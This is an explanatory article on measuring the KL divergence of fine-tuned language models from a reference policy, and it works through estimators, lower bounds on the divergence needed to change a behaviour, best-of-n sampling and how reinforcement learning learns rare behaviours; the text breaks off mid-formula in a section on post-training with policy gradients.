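# KL divergence from a reference policy and whether fine-tuned reasoning models can change their behaviour

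## What is the KL divergence from a reference policy, and how is it measured?

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Researchers who train language models use it to track how far a model has moved from its starting version. Developers first train a model to predict text, then fine-tune it, or train it further on a narrower aim such as following instructions or solving mathematics problems. A reasoning model is fine-tuned to write out its working at length before it answers.

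The KL divergence matters to a dispute about what fine-tuning can do. Some reasoning models end up close to their starting points by this measure. Earlier training may prevent new training from changing these models much, or the new behaviour may have required only a small change. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing what the divergence measures, and research groups measure it in different ways.

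### Language models as policies

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt and the response so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until it draws an end marker. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. A model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses y to any prompt x, written π(y|x). Researchers call the model a policy, a term from reinforcement learning for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in a given situation.

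The base model is the model before fine-tuning. The reference policy, π_ref, is the fixed model against which we measure divergence, and it is usually the base model. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), developers most often use the instruction-tuned model as the reference and sometimes use an earlier checkpoint from the same reinforcement-learning run. In one variant of the method in *DeepSeekMath*, Shao and colleagues (2024) replaced the reference with the current model at the start of every outer round of training. This resets the measured divergence to zero each time, even if the model already differs greatly from the base model.

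Studies of this question often use two kinds of fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate responses written by people or other models. At each position in a response, the update raises the probability of the token that appears there. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own attempts at problems, and an automatic check determines the reward. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) studies a version in which a program extracts the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it matches the known answer and 0 otherwise. Training is on-policy when it uses responses that the model has just generated, as RLVR typically does. Researchers often report the results as pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts.

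*DeepSeekMath* also introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), now a standard algorithm for RLVR. The model writes a group of attempts at the same problem, and the algorithm compares each attempt with the others. The advantage of attempt i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training raises the probability of each token in an attempt with a positive advantage and lowers it when the advantage is negative. Older algorithms trained a second network, often as large as the model itself, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group mean instead, which saves memory. Shao and colleagues scored attempts with a learned reward model, but the calculation is the same when an automatic check scores them.

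If one of a group's eight attempts passes, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the success gets an advantage of about 2.65 and each failure gets about −0.38. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean of 0, so every advantage is 0. The rewards then contribute nothing to the update, even if one attempt went wrong only in its last line. The same problem occurs when all eight pass.

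This happens often enough that training code handles it explicitly. The code described in *Grouped Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, from Ai2, the research institute behind the open OLMo models, skips such groups. *DAPO* (Yu and colleagues, 2025) discards them and keeps sampling problems until the batch is full of mixed groups. Adding this step to an otherwise complete recipe for a 32-billion-parameter model raised its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 42 to 50. The step does little for the hardest problems, though. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that when the group size is fixed, a problem the model rarely solves will nearly always yield a uniform group, which the filter will discard. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt fails all sixteen attempts in a group about 85% of the time, so its pass@16 on that problem is about 15%.

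### The definition and its two directions

The KL divergence of a fine-tuned policy π from a reference policy π_ref, for a given prompt x, is

KL(π‖π_ref) = average, over responses y drawn from π, of log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

The KL divergence is measured by sampling many responses from the tuned model, calculating how many times more probable each one is under the tuned model than under the reference, and averaging the logarithms of these ratios. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one nat corresponds to a factor of e, about 2.72, in probability. Some authors use base-2 logarithms and report bits; one nat is about 1.44 bits. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It has no upper limit, and it is infinite if the tuned model can produce a response that has zero probability under the reference.

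A toy case with two tokens makes the behaviour of the formula visible. At some point in its working, a base model continues with "So" 99% of the time and with "Wait" 1% of the time. After fine-tuning the split is even. Then

KL(tuned‖base) = 0.5 log(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.01) = −0.342 + 1.956 ≈ 1.61 nats.

Exchanging the two models gives a different answer:

KL(base‖tuned) = 0.99 log(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 log(0.01/0.5) = 0.676 − 0.039 ≈ 0.64 nats.

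Although practitioners talk of "KL distance", the KL divergence is not a distance in the mathematical sense, because its value depends on which model's outputs are averaged over. If tuning raises the probability of the token "Wait" from 1% to 50%, that fiftyfold increase gets half the weight in an average over the tuned model's outputs, but only 1% in an average over the base model's.

If the base model's probability of "Wait" had been one in a million instead of one in a hundred, KL(tuned‖base) would be about 6.2 nats, while KL(base‖tuned) would barely change, to 0.69. KL(tuned‖base) is therefore large when the tuned model starts doing something the base model almost never did. Dropping a habit raises it much less. For a model that goes from an even split to 99% "So", it is only 0.64. KL(base‖tuned) is largest when the tuned model no longer does what the base model did often. Lambert also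 describes the two penalties this way.

Training uses both directions. A penalty for drifting from the reference is nearly always KL(π‖π_ref), while SFT uses the other order. Lambert shows in *Lecture 10*, which accompanies the textbook, that minimising the SFT loss is the same as minimising KL(data‖π), where "data" is the distribution that the example responses come from. The loss and the divergence differ only by the entropy of the data, which training the model cannot change.

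The only safe way to specify a KL divergence is to write out its arguments in order. The usual labels, "forward" and "reverse", are ambiguous because they depend on which distribution an author treats as the target. The letters p and q are also used inconsistently. Schulman (2020) samples from q in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a widely used blog post, while Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) call the sampled distribution p in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*.

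### From tokens to whole responses

The toy case concerned one token, but a reasoning model may write thousands. Since the probability of a response is a product of token probabilities, its logarithm is a sum, and the divergence splits up accordingly:

KL(π‖π_ref) = average, over responses drawn from π, of Σₜ KL(π(·|hₜ)‖π_ref(·|hₜ)),

where hₜ is the prompt together with all the tokens before position t. This is the chain rule for the KL divergence. At each position one compares the two models' next-token distributions, given the same preceding text, and adds up the results. The preceding text has to come from π. A place in the argument that the tuned model never reaches adds nothing to the sum, however strongly the two models would disagree there.

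Small per-token divergences add up over a long response. At an average of 0.01 nats per token, the tuned model typically gives the token it writes about 1% more probability than the reference does. Over a response of 5,000 tokens, the total is 50 nats, which means that the two models' probabilities for a typical response differ by a factor of e⁵⁰, or roughly 5 × 10²¹. The same model can therefore seem barely changed or completely transformed, depending on whether the divergence is reported per token or per response.

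The total also doesn't show which positions the divergence comes from. Fifty nats could come from a hundredth of a nat at each of 5,000 positions, which might be a slight, uniform shift in style. It could also come from 31 positions like the "So"/"Wait" case, at 1.61 nats each, with perfect agreement everywhere else. In that case, the model has changed its decisions at a few positions but writes the same way between them. Distinguishing these cases requires the divergence at each token.

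### Estimating the divergence from samples

Nobody can compute the divergence over whole responses exactly, because it is a sum over every possible response, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵⁰⁰⁰ responses of 5,000 tokens alone. Researchers instead estimate it by sampling responses from the tuned model, computing the probability each model gives to every token in them, and averaging a simple formula of these probabilities.

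Schulman set out three such formulas, known as k1, k2 and k3. In each, r is π_ref/π, the probability of the sampled token (or response) under the reference divided by its probability under the tuned model. k1 is −log r, the log ratio from the definition. Its average over many samples is correct, but individual values vary widely and are negative when the sample is more likely under the reference than under the tuned model. k2 is ½(log r)². It is never negative, and its average is nearly correct when the two models are close. Schulman derived k3, which is r − 1 − log r, by adding r − 1 to k1. The added term averages zero over samples from π, so k3 has the same average as k1. k3 is also never negative, because log r never exceeds r − 1.

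Applied to the toy case, where the true KL(tuned‖base) is 1.61 nats, they give these values:

| Estimator | Formula | If the sample is "So" | If the sample is "Wait" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −log r | −0.68 | 3.91 | 1.61 |
| k2 | ½(log r)² | 0.23 | 7.65 | 3.94 |
| k3 | r − 1 − log r | 0.30 | 2.93 | 1.61 |

Here k2 is off by more than a factor of two because the models are far apart at this position. Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of normal distributions. When the true divergence was 0.005 nats, single values of k1 had a standard deviation 20 times the true value, compared with 1.42 times for k2 and k3, and the bias of k2 was only 0.2%. When the true divergence was 0.5 nats, the bias of k2 grew to 25%, and the standard deviation was 1.7 times the true value for k3 and 2 times for k1. So k3's advantage over k1 is large when the distributions nearly coincide and shrinks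 as they separate.

Amini and colleagues found a case in which k3 does much worse than k1. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write positive film reviews, then measured its divergence from the original using 4,000 sampled responses for each of 512 prompts. The divergence was 6.76 nats per response. Single-sample estimates had a standard deviation of 0.16 with k1 and 2.54 with k3, and the k3 average was too low, at 6.28. k3 does worse because r is enormous for responses that the original model wrote often and the tuned model rarely writes, in this case negative reviews. A single such response can dominate the average. Amini and colleagues attribute the low average to numerical instability in computing the ratio. They applied the formula to whole responses, whereas GRPO applies it to each token, where the ratios are usually far less extreme. Their result is a reason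 to distrust k3 on whole responses from a model that has moved far from its reference, but it may not apply to the per-token values in a GRPO log.

They also proposed a better method, which samples responses as before but computes the exact divergence between the two next-token distributions at each position, instead of looking only at the sampled token. This is feasible because the model already computes a probability for every possible next token, whereas summing over all possible responses is impractical. In the film-review experiment, the method cut the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11, and its estimate can never be negative.

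All these methods assume that the samples come from π. PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, the documentation for one implementation of k3, says that if the text comes from any other source, the formula still gives some non-negative divergence, but it estimates neither KL(π‖π_ref) nor KL(π_ref‖π). This matters in large training systems, where the responses in a batch often come from a slightly older copy of the model.

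### A bounded alternative

Some researchers avoid the KL divergence when they compare models token by token. The Qwen Pilot Team (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, a study of what RLVR changes in a model, used the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead. It takes the halfway mixture of the two distributions, M = ½(π + π_ref), and averages the KL divergence of each from that mixture:

JS = ½ KL(π‖M) + ½ KL(π_ref‖M).

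The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the same in either order and never exceeds log 2 (about 0.69 nats), so a few extreme positions cannot dominate an average. It also stays finite when one model gives a token zero probability, which is common in practice. Many systems sample with a top-p cutoff, which keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to p, discards the rest and rescales what remains. In the toy case, a cutoff of p = 0.95 removes "Wait" from the base model's distribution. KL(tuned‖base) becomes infinite, while the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.22.

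Because the Jensen–Shannon divergence is bounded, it barely distinguishes a token that was uncommon in the base model from one that was almost absent. In the toy case without a cutoff, it is 0.19, and it would be 0.22 if "Wait" had started at one in a million. KL(tuned‖base) would change by 4.6 nats. Token values also don't add up to a value for the response, since the response's own Jensen–Shannon divergence cannot exceed 0.69, however long the text is. The measure is therefore poorly suited to calculating the total difference between two models, though it works well for finding the positions where they differ.

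### Why published figures often cannot be compared

Two papers can report "the KL from the base model" with values that differ a thousandfold, largely because of how they account for response length. GRPO as Shao and colleagues define it averages k3 over the tokens of each response, so the logged value for the model described above would be about 0.01. Ai2's code logs a sum over the tokens of each response, along with k2 and k3 versions, and the sum would be about 50. Summed figures also grow when responses get longer, as they often do in reasoning training, even if the divergence at each token doesn't change. Lambert shows the log of one GRPO run made with Ai2's code on OLMo-2-7B, an open seven-billion-parameter model. Over about a million training episodes with no penalty on divergence, the reward climbed while the logged KL rose and then fluctuated. It isn't possible to tell from the curve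 alone how much of that rise came from longer answers.

The value also depends on the direction of the divergence, and papers do not always use the direction that training penalises. According to Lambert, *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld et al., 2026), a study of how fine-tuned models forget earlier skills, uses KL(base‖tuned). For the toy model, that direction gives 0.64, while the usual penalty, KL(tuned‖base), gives 1.61.

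They also measured it on prompts from the new task. Any measured KL divergence is an average over some set of prompts, and fine-tuning seldom changes a model equally on all of them. If a model changes by 1.61 nats on one prompt in a hundred and not at all on the rest, the average is 0.016 nats. The average over only the affected prompts would be a hundred times larger.

The result also depends on which model wrote the text that the two models are scored on. The Qwen Pilot Team used text written by the RL-trained model, so that the comparison covers the situations that model gets into. Text from the base model covers different situations and changes what the formulas estimate. Averaged over the base model's output, k1 gives −KL(base‖tuned), which is −0.64 in the toy case.

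Finally, truncation can make a KL figure depend on how the code handles missing tokens. KL(tuned‖base) is 1.61 for the full distributions, but it is infinite when the base model's distribution is cut down to "So" alone. Code that skips the missing token returns −0.35, even though KL divergence is never negative, and code that gives it a probability of one in a million returns 6.2.

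## How much divergence does a change of behaviour require?

A behaviour, for this purpose, is anything that a response either does or doesn't do. It might open with a certain phrase, contain a certain word or reach the right answer. Suppose that, on a given prompt, the reference policy shows the behaviour with probability p and the fine-tuned policy shows it with probability q. Whatever kind of training produced the change,

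KL(π‖π_ref) ≥ q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The right-hand side is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one that lands heads with probability q and one that lands heads with probability p. It is zero when q equals p and grows as they move apart.

### Proof of the lower bound

Sort all possible responses into those that show the behaviour and those that don't. Drawing a response from the tuned policy is then equivalent to a two-stage draw: toss a coin that comes up "yes" with probability q, then pick a response from the matching group. Write π_yes and π_no for the tuned policy's distributions within the two groups, and π_ref,yes and π_ref,no for the reference's. If a response y shows the behaviour, its probability is q·π_yes(y) under the tuned policy and p·π_ref,yes(y) under the reference, so the log ratio is a sum:

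ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)] = ln(q/p) + ln[π_yes(y)/π_ref,yes(y)].

A response without the behaviour gives the same expression with 1 − q, 1 − p and the "no" distributions. A fraction q of the tuned policy's responses show the behaviour, so averaging over those responses gives

KL(π‖π_ref) = [q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))] + [q KL(π_yes‖π_ref,yes) + (1 − q) KL(π_no‖π_ref,no)].

The first bracket, the behaviour term, depends only on how often the behaviour occurs. The second bracket, the remainder, covers every other change, such as which version of the behaviour the model tends to produce and how it writes when it doesn't show the behaviour. The remainder can't be negative because a KL divergence never is, so dropping it gives the lower bound.

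Chlon and Huang (2026) prove this identity in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, where they compare a model's predictions with and without a piece of context. The algebra doesn't depend on why the two distributions differ. In one experiment, they took a network that estimates depth from photographs and removed a camera view that showed the point being estimated. The network's predictions diverged by 1.62 bits on average. Changes in the probability of a yes-or-no claim, that the depth lay within a fixed interval, accounted for 0.84 bits. The remaining 0.78 bits came from probability moving among depths inside the interval and among depths outside it.

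Other papers derive the bound in one step from the data processing inequality, a theorem that summarising samples never increases the divergence between their distributions. Here the summary reduces each response to "yes" or "no". *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies this argument to a language model that learns to solve a problem it used to get wrong.

### The cheapest policy

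A policy attains the bound when its remainder is zero, which means it changes only how often the behaviour occurs. Such a policy multiplies the reference's probability of every response that shows the behaviour by q/p, and that of every other response by (1 − q)/(1 − p). If the behaviour rises from 1% to 90%, the factors are 90 and about 0.10.

Suppose the base model checks its answer in 1% of responses, by substitution in 0.6% and by redoing the calculation in 0.4%. Of all policies that check 90% of the time, the one with the lowest KL divergence from the base model uses substitution in 54% of responses and recalculation in 36%. Its divergence is 3.8 nats. A policy that also checks 90% of the time but always by recalculation has a divergence 0.8 nats above that minimum. If a policy checked at the same rate but always used one form of words that made up a millionth of the base model's checks,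 its divergence would be about 12.4 nats above the minimum.

When q is 1, the policy with the smallest divergence is the reference with every response that lacks the behaviour filtered out, and its divergence is ln(1/p). Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves that no other policy with perfect success is as close to the reference. His toy example has five responses, three of them valid, with reference probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18. The filtered model gives the valid responses probabilities of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, and its divergence is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A policy that always gives the first valid response would also get a perfect score from an automatic check, but its divergence is 2.30 nats.

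Rejection sampling draws responses from the reference and discards the failures, which produces exactly the filtered distribution. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, use this fact to argue that reinforcement learning tends towards solutions close to the reference, whereas supervised fine-tuning can end much further away. The lower bound therefore poorly predicts how far a given training run will diverge.

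A neural network may also be unable to exactly match the filtered model, which is the policy that shows the behaviour with the least divergence. The network would have to multiply the reference's probability of each token by the factor by which that token changes the reference's chance of eventually showing the behaviour. This is easy when the behaviour is a fixed opening phrase, but when it is a correct final answer, the network would have to estimate at every token how likely the reference is to succeed from there. Any errors in those estimates add to the remainder.

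### The cost of common and rare behaviours

The table gives the minimum KL(π‖π_ref), in nats, for a behaviour at four starting probabilities.

| Probability before training | Raised to 50% | Raised to 90% | Raised to 99% | Raised to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.51 | 1.76 | 2.22 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 1.61 | 3.82 | 4.50 | 4.61 |
| 0.1% | 2.76 | 5.89 | 6.78 | 6.91 |
| One in a million | 6.21 | 12.11 | 13.62 | 13.82 |

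A behaviour with a probability of one in a million is 10,000 times rarer than one at 1%, but raising it to 90% requires only about three times as much divergence, because the divergence depends on the logarithm of the starting probability p. For a rare behaviour raised to probability q, it is close to q ln(1/p) − H(q), where H(q) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q and never exceeds 0.69 nats. At a target of 90%, each tenfold drop in the starting probability adds about 2.1 nats.

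Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies the 50% column to models that recommend one of two options. If a model recommends one option 90%, 99% or 99.9% of the time, bringing it to an even split takes at least 0.51, 1.61 or 2.76 nats. Park compares the same model under different prompts and treats the vendor's training as a limit on how far a prompt can move it. Park concludes that strong defaults become effectively irreversible when that limit is tight. This depends mostly on the limit, because making the alternative ten times rarer raises the minimum by only about 1.15 nats.

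Rao and colleagues are also concerned about rare behaviours, arguing that a model trained on problems it rarely solves must move too far for stable training. By their formula, reaching 90% on a problem requires a divergence of at least 0.37 nats if the model solved it once in two attempts, and 2.2 nats if it solved it once in sixteen. They trained the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on pairs of its own right and wrong answers. It averaged 21.7 over five mathematics benchmarks with two attempts per problem and 20.7 with sixteen. The larger divergence and faulty training data may both have contributed to this drop. In a test with another model, mathematicians rejected 28% of the solutions that had passed the automatic check on problems needing two attempts, and 49% on problems needing five to eight.

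The bound applies to each prompt separately, and averaging p over prompts first can understate the divergence a change requires. If a model solves every problem in a set half the time, raising its success rate to 90% requires at least 0.37 nats per response. If it instead solves half the problems 99% of the time and the other half 1% of the time, its average is still 50%, but the smallest divergence that achieves 90% overall is about 1.6 nats per response, nearly all of it on the hard problems.

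The bound also limits how rare a behaviour can have been before training. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) rearranges it to show that, for a divergence of D nats, p must exceed q·exp(−D/q − 1). If a tuned model shows a behaviour 90% of the time and has a divergence of 3 nats from its reference, the reference must have shown it more than 1.2% of the time. Solving the original inequality numerically gives a tighter minimum of about 2.5%.

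All these figures are for KL(π‖π_ref). In the other direction, KL(π_ref‖π), as in the "So"/"Wait" case, the divergence required to make a rare behaviour common hardly depends on how rare it was. Raising its probability to 90% requires at least 2.2 nats from 1% and at least 2.3 nats from one in a million.

### Comparison with best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling gives a sense of scale for these numbers. It improves a model's output without any training: draw n responses from the reference, score them and keep the highest-scoring one. The responses kept in this way follow a new distribution, whose divergence from the reference is approximately

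ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 100, this is about 3.6 nats, slightly less than the divergence needed to raise a behaviour's probability from 1% to 90%. Raising it from one in a million to 90% needs 12.1 nats, which would take an n of about half a million.

The formula follows from ranking the responses. Let u be the share of the reference's responses that score no higher than the chosen one. For a single random response, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its probability density is n·uⁿ⁻¹, so the log ratio of the two densities is ln n + (n − 1) ln u. The average of ln u over best-of-n choices is −1/n, so the KL divergence, which is the average log ratio, is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

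*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula is in general only an upper bound, though many papers had treated it as exact. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) showed that it is exact when every response has its own score and the scores vary continuously, which requires infinitely many possible responses. In practice, the formula is accurate when the n samples are unlikely to include the same response twice. Beirami and colleagues show that if no response has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 100, a δ of one in two million keeps the error to about 0.01 nats, and most long responses are far less probable than that.

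The formula overestimates the divergence when a few responses are common. In an example from Beirami and colleagues, a model gives one of two answers with equal probability, and one answer scores higher. As n grows, best-of-n sampling almost always returns the better answer, so its divergence approaches ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit. They also tested Gemma 9B, an open model from Google, on the prompt "What is the capital of France?" and found that the formula already overestimated the divergence at n of about 20.

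A pass-or-fail score has a similar effect. If 1% of the reference's responses pass and ties are broken at random, the best of 100 responses passes 63% of the time. Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the relative probabilities among passing responses or among failing ones, so it attains the lower bound. Its divergence is 2.3 nats, compared with 3.6 from the formula.

Some changes are a matter of degree, such as a rise in a model's average score. Mroueh proves a lower bound for these too, provided that extreme scores are no more common under the reference than in a normal distribution. Raising the average by Δ then requires at least Δ²/(2σ²) nats, where σ measures the spread of the reference's scores. If the scores are normally distributed, σ is their standard deviation, so a rise of two standard deviations requires at least 2 nats and a rise of three requires at least 4.5. The best of 100 normally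 distributed scores is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, a rise that requires at least 3.1 nats. Best-of-100 uses 3.6 nats, which is fairly close to the minimum.

### One-off and repeated costs

The number of words that change in a response is a poor guide to the divergence. Suppose a base model opens its answer to some prompt in French once in a thousand times, and then always continues in French. If a tuned model always uses the French opening and then continues as the base model would, its responses will share almost no words with the usual English ones, but its divergence is only ln 1000, or about 6.9 nats. After the opening, the two models give every later token the same probability, so by the chain rule those tokens add nothing to the divergence, however long the response is.

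Now suppose that a tuned model never uses the word "however", while the base model has a 2% chance of writing it at each of 500 positions. The way to avoid the word with the least KL divergence is to set its probability to zero and scale up the others in proportion. This adds ln(1/0.98), or about 0.02 nats, at each position, and about 10.1 nats in total. The change removes only about ten words from a typical response, and many readers wouldn't notice it. It still produces more divergence than switching the whole response to French, because it adds divergence at every position where the base model might have used the word.

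The lower bound for the whole response gives the same total. The base model would avoid the word at all 500 positions with probability 0.98⁵⁰⁰, or about one in 24,000, and the natural logarithm of 24,000 is 10.1. The base model would rarely produce a response of that length without "however", even though such a response looks ordinary. Halving the word's frequency, from 2% to 1% at each position, would require a divergence of only 1.6 nats.

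These totals assume that the chance of the word at one position doesn't depend on whether it has already appeared. *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026), a paper on training a model to direct other models, uses the rule that n independent repetitions of a change add n times as much divergence as one. Repetitions in real text are often not independent. If the base model used "however" about 33 times in 30% of its responses and never in the others, the average would still be ten uses per response. Avoiding the word would then require a divergence of only ln(1/0.7), or 0.36 nats, because the tuned model could always write the kind of response that never contains it.

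The same reasoning applies to habits that training adds. Suppose a solution has twenty steps and the base model checks any given step with probability 1%. If the checks are independent, a tuned model that checks every step diverges from the base model by at least 92 nats. If the base model instead has a 50% chance of checking a step whenever it checked the previous one, the first check adds 4.6 nats and each of the other nineteen adds 0.69, for a total of about 18. Training can therefore establish a pattern throughout a response with much less divergence when the base model tends to continue that pattern once it has started.

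### The cost of a change and the search for it

The lower bound applies to the finished policy, however training finds it. The 12.1 nats needed to raise a behaviour from one in a million to 90% are only 0.0024 nats per token over a 5,000-token response. But a model that shows the behaviour once in a million responses needs about a million attempts, on average, to produce the first example that reinforcement learning could reward. Supervised fine-tuning on examples from another source avoids that search, though the minimum divergence is the same.

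## Can reinforcement learning teach a behaviour the base model almost never shows?

Reinforcement learning can teach a behaviour that the base model almost never shows, but the rarer the behaviour, the more attempts it takes. If p is the base model's probability of showing the behaviour, the average number of attempts needed for a first success grows with 1/p, while the minimum KL divergence needed to teach it grows only with ln(1/p). A single success changes the model very little, so the model has to produce the behaviour many times during training before it becomes common.

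### Why learning from a rare start is slow

Suppose a model makes only one choice, whether or not to show the behaviour, and a single adjustable number θ, called a logit, controls that choice through p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The logit is 0 when p is 50% and about −6.9 when p is 0.1%. A response earns a reward of 1 if it shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise. Policy-gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO, change θ in proportion to the reward times the slope of the log probability of the response. For a response that shows the behaviour, that slope is 1 − p. Such responses occur with probability p and the others earn nothing, so the expected update is

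p × (1 − p) × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p(1 − p).

Subtracting the mean reward, as GRPO does, doesn't change the expected update, which is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.001 when p is 0.1%.

Rarity slows learning a second time, because p itself changes by only p(1 − p) for each unit of change in θ. The growth rate of p is therefore proportional to p²(1 − p)². Integrating this gives the time to rise from a starting probability p to 50%, even if every update equals its exact average:

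1/p − 1/(1 − p) + 2 ln((1 − p)/p).

This comes to 108 units of time if p starts at 1% and 1,013 units if it starts at 0.1%. Raising p from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about half of those 1,013 units. The reward curve would look flat for most of such a run and then rise steeply.

Supervised fine-tuning on examples of the behaviour raises ln p directly, so its update is 1 − p, which stays close to 1 however rare the behaviour is. With the same step size, training takes 7.9 units of time if p starts at 0.1% and 14.8 if it starts at one in a million. The training time grows with ln(1/p), as the divergence does, while the time for reinforcement learning grows with 1/p.

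Reinforcement learning doesn't have to maximise p itself. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, worked out what several algorithms maximise when the reward is pass or fail. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, maximises p. GRPO approximately maximises the arcsine of √p, and rejection sampling, which trains only on the successful attempts, approximately maximises ln p. All three quantities are largest when p is 1, but they have very different slopes when p is small. For the single logit at p = 0.1%, their formulas give these expected updates:

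| Method | Quantity it maximises | Unlimited attempts per problem | 16 attempts per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | p | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| GRPO | 2 arcsin √p | 0.032 | 0.004 |
| Rejection sampling | ln p | 0.999 | 0.016 |

The last two methods have a smaller advantage with 16 attempts per problem because 98.4% of groups contain no success and produce no update. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) develops the ln p approach by dividing each update by the group's success rate, so that a rare success counts for more. More attempts per problem bring the method closer to maximising ln p, but a group without a success still produces no update. An algorithm that instead sampled each problem until it succeeded would need far fewer updates, but in the one-logit case it would need as many attempts in total as REINFORCE.

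Learning can be slower still when a fairly good alternative starts out more likely than the best action. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) describes a choice among three actions, with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. In one run, the policy started with probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94%, and was close to the best policy after 100 iterations. When the first two probabilities were swapped, so that the best action started at 1% and the second-best at 5%, this took more than 7,000 iterations.

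*Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) explains the delay. An action's logit grows at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage. At the start, both good actions have a large advantage over the average, but the second-best is five times as common, so its logit grows more than four times as fast. Once it dominates, the average reward is near 0.9. The best action then has a small probability and an advantage of only about 0.1, so its logit grows slowly. Similarly, a familiar method that works 90% of the time could slow the learning of a rare one that always works. Mei and Osband propose giving more weight to improbable successes. They prove that, in an idealised version of their method, the time to escape the second-best action grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between the two actions' starting probabilities. The proof assumes exact gradients,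 which leaves out the wait for a rare action to appear, and a separate logit for each action. They also construct a case with shared parameters in which the method gets stuck.

### Coverage and the cost of search

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, asked whether a cleverer algorithm could avoid the search altogether. Their answer depends on the base model's coverage, which is how much probability it already gives to good responses. They measure it with the coefficient

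C = the largest value of π\*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over all prompts x and responses y,

where π\* is the policy with the highest average reward after subtracting a penalty of β for each nat of divergence from π_ref. A large C means poor coverage. It is roughly the number of responses one must draw from the reference before a high reward turns up by chance.

The coefficient is at least as large as the exponential of the divergence. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a set of positive ratios is never less than the exponential of their average logarithm. The largest ratio is at least as large as the average, so

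C ≥ average of π\*/π_ref over responses from π\* ≥ exp(KL(π\*‖π_ref)).

A target policy 12 nats from the reference therefore has a C of at least e¹², or about 163,000. C equals the exponential of the divergence when the ratio is the same for every response the target policy can give. This is true of the reference with all its failures filtered out, which π\* approaches as the penalty β goes to zero. Its ratio is 1/p for every success and its divergence is ln(1/p), so the average number of samples needed to find a success is exactly the exponential of the divergence.

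In other cases, C is very large even though the divergence is small. Suppose the target policy gives a certain response 1% of the time, the reference gives it once in a million times, and the two otherwise agree. The divergence is only 0.08 nats, but C is 10,000. A target with a small divergence from the reference can still be hard to find, because C depends on the largest ratio rather than the average log ratio.

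Foster and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an algorithm must draw a number of samples proportional to C, up to a limit set by the penalty β. The proof covers algorithms that can request samples from any policy in a simple family. In this family, each response has a fixed list of numerical features, and training adjusts only the weights on those features, much like training only the last layer of a language model. Their worst case has one prompt and one hidden response that earns a high reward. The algorithm can either draw about C responses from the reference or guess weights until one setting makes the hidden response likely, and the number of guesses needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

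Poor coverage doesn't have to increase the number of reward checks, however. The same work introduces an algorithm that draws many responses but scores only those whose features differ enough from the ones it has already scored. The number of checks then depends on the number of features rather than on C, though the number of samples still grows with C. This would save a lot of work if people had to judge each response. In RLVR the check is usually a short program, so generating the responses probably takes more compute than checking them.

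The result is a worst case for a simplified kind of model. In a real model, a rare behaviour may be closely related to common ones, and training on those could make it more likely before the model ever shows it. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) uses "coverage" in a different sense, to mean how well reward estimates based on the reference policy's responses carry over to other responses. Its results therefore don't contradict the limit on search.

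### The base-model barrier

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, analyse how training time depends on the base model's chance of success on each prompt. They train only the last layer and assume that each prompt has exactly one correct response, N tokens long. They describe how easy the task is by a margin γ, meaning that some setting of the weights scores each correct token at least γ above every alternative.

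Suppose the policy that writes the training responses gives the correct one a probability of at least α. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a version of policy gradient then reaches a success rate of 1 − ε after about

1/(αγ²ε)

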